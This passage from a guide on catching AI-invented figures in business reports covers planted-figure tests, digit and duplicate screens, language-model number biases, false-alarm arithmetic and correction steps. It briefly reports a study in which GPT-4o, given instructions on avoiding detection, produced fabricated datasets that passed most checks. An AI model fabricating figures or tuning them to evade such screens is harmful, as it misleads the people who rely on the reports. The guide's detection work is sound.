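Tracing doesn't show what happens when an invented figure enters the pipeline. To find out, the retailer can plant 40 of them in a test copy and count how many the scheme blocks or labels as having no source. The results might look like this:

| How the invented figure enters | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent writes it to the revenue table | 10 | 10 |
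| A model puts it in the commentary | 10 | 9 |
| Someone pastes it into a slide | 10 | 9 |
| An analyst uploads it in a spreadsheet | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 34 |

The catch rate in the test is 85%, but another 40 figures would probably give a different result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range for the true rate, where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number planted and *z* is 1.96:

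(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 34 out of 40, the range is about 71% to 93%. Catching 340 out of 400 would narrow it to 81% to 88%. The range for the ten spreadsheet uploads alone is 31% to 83%, which is too wide to be a useful measurement, but the retailer now knows to check those uploads first.

The invented figures should come from the models that staff use, because a person might choose values that are too easy to spot. Reviewers shouldn't know which figures are invented, and someone outside the team should keep the list. The retailer also has to count false alarms on the genuine figures, because a program that flagged everything would catch all 40 invented ones.

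### Testing readers' decisions

Few companies have enough managers for an experiment with separate groups. The retailer can instead give each manager two similar decisions, such as whether to renew the leases of two shops, and flag one shop's revenue as an estimate. Half the managers see the flag on the first shop and half on the second, so differences between the shops cancel out.

Suppose that, of 20 managers, ten postpone the decision only for the flagged shop, two only for the unflagged shop, and eight treat both the same. If the flag made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time, so the flag probably had an effect.

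The test should record what managers do, such as approving the lease, opening the source or phoning the shop. Asking whether they trust the figure isn't enough, since the NASA scientists who trusted a model less still kept about as much of its text. The test should also include some flagged figures that are too small to affect the decision. If managers postpone those decisions as well, the flag causes delay without any benefit.

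### Benford's law, last digits and duplicates

Fraud investigators use statistical tests to search large sets of figures for invented ones. These tests are tempting for detecting AI-generated figures because they can be run without a label or a source.

**Benford's law** describes how often each digit from 1 to 9 comes first in many collections of real figures. The expected share for digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Growth helps explain the pattern. If a company's revenue grows 10% a year, it takes about seven years to get from 1m to 2m but only about one year from 9m to 10m, so it starts with a 1 for much longer than with a 9.

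Benford's law works only for some data. According to a review of such tests, *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025), it needs at least 250 values, ideally ranging from 1 to 100,000, without much rounding. The retailer's supplier invoices might qualify. West's daily shop totals wouldn't, because they average about 860, so even genuine totals would start with an 8 far more often than the law predicts.

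**Last-digit tests** check whether the final digits in a set of figures are close to random. In figures with several digits, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear last about 10% of the time, or about 50 times among 500 figures. To measure the departure from this, an analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected count for each digit, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. If 7 appears 80 times and the others about 47 times each, the sum is 20. With random digits, the sum would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time.

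A related test checks how often the last two digits are equal, which should be about 10% of the time. *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Data* (2013) applied it to laboratory cell counts and found 636 equal pairs among 5,155 values, when about 516 would be expected. Chance would almost never produce such a large excess. But ordinary business practices can also make genuine figures fail these tests. If every price in a shop ends in .99 or .00, many of its sales figures will too.

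**Duplicate checks** look for values or whole rows that repeat too often. They need unrounded data because rounding makes chance matches more common. If 100 figures could each take any of 1,000 equally likely values, about five pairs would match by chance. Two identical invoices for 18,362.47 are more suspicious, though they may have a legitimate explanation, such as two months' rent.

None of these tests can judge West's 2.00m, because a single figure has no distribution to examine.

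### The digits that language models produce

Models favour certain numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 families of models that anyone can download for a random number and calculated the probability of each answer. After training to follow instructions, the models almost never chose multiples of ten. These numbers received at most 12% of the probability they would have had if all numbers were equally likely, compared with 92 to 112% before that training. For numbers from 1 to 100, the models also typically favoured odd numbers by about two to one.

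People who make up figures often round them, which produces too many zeros and fives. A check designed to find rounding could therefore miss figures from a model that produces too few zeros. A list of suspicious numbers wouldn't work either, because Ansari found no number that most models favoured in ranges larger than 1 to 10.

Benford's law may be even less useful. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) gave six models arithmetic problems whose answers contained every digit equally often, and the models still produced too many small digits. When Mistral-7B made a mistake, the first wrong digit followed Benford's law closely. If models invent revenue figures in the same way, those figures could pass a Benford's law test. However, the researchers used small, older models and didn't ask them for business figures.

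The evidence on duplicates is mixed. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that chat models avoided repeats when asked for ten random numbers. But *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) found that tables invented by models for scientific papers repeated values more than real tables did. Inventing a plausible table is closer to what happens in a business report than listing random numbers.

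### How well screening works

Huang and colleagues combined many such signs, including how predictable a table's numbers were compared with its headings. Their screen caught 93% of the papers that GPT-4o had invented and wrongly flagged about 5% of human papers. They had trained it on other GPT-4o papers, and it caught only 22% of papers by the newer GPT-5.2, with about the same rate of false alarms. A company's screen would have the same problem if the company changed models.

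Screens for fabricated data work well when the fabrication method is known. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* reports almost perfect detection of fake tumour data, but the researchers had made the fakes themselves with three known methods.

Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, ran 304 checks on 12 datasets that GPT-4o invented, and 103 found a sign of fabrication. Last-digit patterns accounted for seven of these signs and weekend appointments for 12. The retailer could look for sales on days when a shop was closed. When the researchers gave the model detailed instructions on avoiding detection, only 14 of the 304 checks found anything, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic. That result matters more for deliberate fraud than for a chatbot filling a gap.

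The best field test concerns people rather than models. Bosnjak, Dahm and colleagues (2024), in *Potential COVID-19 test fraud detection*, screened billing data from 907 German test centres, of which the authorities already suspected 93:

| Test | Flagged among the 93 suspected centres | Flagged among the other 814 |
|---|---|---|
| Benford's law | 10 (10.8%) | 57 (7.0%) |
| Last digit | 8 (8.6%) | 44 (5.4%) |

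Both tests missed around nine in ten of the suspected centres. But suspicion isn't proof of fraud, and some of the newly flagged centres deserved investigation. Of the centres that the last-digit test flagged, 34.6% were new cases in which investigators confirmed the suspicion. The share was 41.0% among centres flagged by at least two of the study's four methods.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better screen would raise mostly false alarms if invented figures were rare. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 10,000 figures are invented, and a screen catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

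| | Invented | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 alarms, 80 (13.9%) are correct. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 96 hours. If the catch rate fell to 22%, as it did for GPT-5.2 papers, 22 of 517 alarms would be correct, or about 4%.

Flagging a figure only when two screens both flag it would help if their errors were independent. The pair would catch 64 invented figures and wrongly flag about 25 genuine ones, so 72% of the flagged figures would be invented. But digit tests run on the same data are unlikely to have independent errors.

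Narrowing the search is more useful. In the coverage example, 700 figures had no label or were labelled "unknown". If 90 of the 100 invented figures were among them, the same screen would flag about 100 figures in this group, 72 of them correctly. Good labels therefore improve screening more than a better digit test would.

An alarm should prompt someone to check the figure before judging it. Crone and Green warn that an anomaly alone isn't enough to conclude that anyone committed misconduct. Until someone has looked for the source, the verification status should read "flagged by screen, unchecked".

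### When a fabricated figure has been published

Some invented figures will get through, and a company that corrects them in a hurry can add new errors. In June 2026 Michael Roberts, an economist at the University of Hawaiʻi, published a report that favoured solar power over a new gas plant. It gave the price of large solar farms as 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, which was the 2018 price. The current price was 21 to 23 cents, according to Civil Beat (2026).

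Roberts quickly issued a correction, which said that prices for solar with storage on the US mainland had been "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, when they had doubled. According to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* (2026), an AI assistant had summarised a study wrongly and Roberts hadn't checked the summary. An audit of the whole report then found further mistakes, including an overstated cost for the gas project. Roberts withdrew the report on 7 July and expects its main conclusion to survive.

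Suppose the retailer discovers in November that a chatbot invented the 2.00m for West in its published third-quarter report, and that the ledger shows 1.50m. It could respond in this order:

1. **Keep the evidence.** Save the report, the figure's record and the logs before anyone corrects them.
2. **Trace every figure that used it.** The record number leads to the 12.00m total, the 9.1% growth rate and the slides that link to them. Copies without a record number need a text search for all three figures.
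3. **Restate or withdraw.** Growth was really 4.5%. If the report says only that revenue grew, the retailer can restate the figures. If its main recommendation depended on growth above 5%, the retailer should withdraw it until someone has reconsidered it.
4. **Tell the people who decided on it.** Each of them needs the old figure, the new one and a list of the decisions that may have relied on it.
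5. **Correct the step that let it through.** Check the other figures from the same step, repair it, and add the same kind of invention to the next planting test.

The corrected figures need the same checks as any others. If the original figure also appeared in a listed company's published accounts, the company has to involve its auditors and lawyers from the start.

Replacing a report on a website does not alert people who have already read the old version. Fortune wrote that Deloitte's revised report for the Australian government was "quietly uploaded". The Hawaiʻi State Energy Office (2026) handled an ordinary spreadsheet error better. A consultant had misplaced a parenthesis, which left fuel costs out of one option in an energy study. Two people, one of whom had not worked on the study, reviewed the spreadsheet again, and a letter to a legislator explained the error and which result it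 affected.

### Signs that the scheme is decaying

A labelling scheme can keep running long after people have stopped paying attention to it. The system's own logs show some early signs:

| Sign | What may be wrong | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and statuses never change | Nobody replaces estimates or records checks | The figures come from a stable feed |
| The share of "unknown" rises | A new tool or export drops the labels | Staff have stopped guessing at labels |
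| Approvals take seconds | People sign without looking | The reviewer studied the evidence elsewhere |
| Reviewers never reject anything | The review has become a formality | Earlier checks already remove the bad figures |
| Exceptions keep getting renewed | A temporary estimate has become permanent | The repair really is taking that long |

If West's figure is still labelled "estimated, unchecked" in December, although the feed recovered in October, the job that replaces estimates has probably failed. If the head of group reporting approves 40 estimates in two minutes, that is an average of three seconds each, hardly enough to read the range.

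A fall in the share of figures labelled "unknown" can also be a bad sign if staff are only guessing at labels. The retailer can check for this by tracing a few dozen of the newly labelled figures. If approvals are suspiciously fast, it can put an obviously faulty estimate in the test copy and see whether the reviewer signs it.
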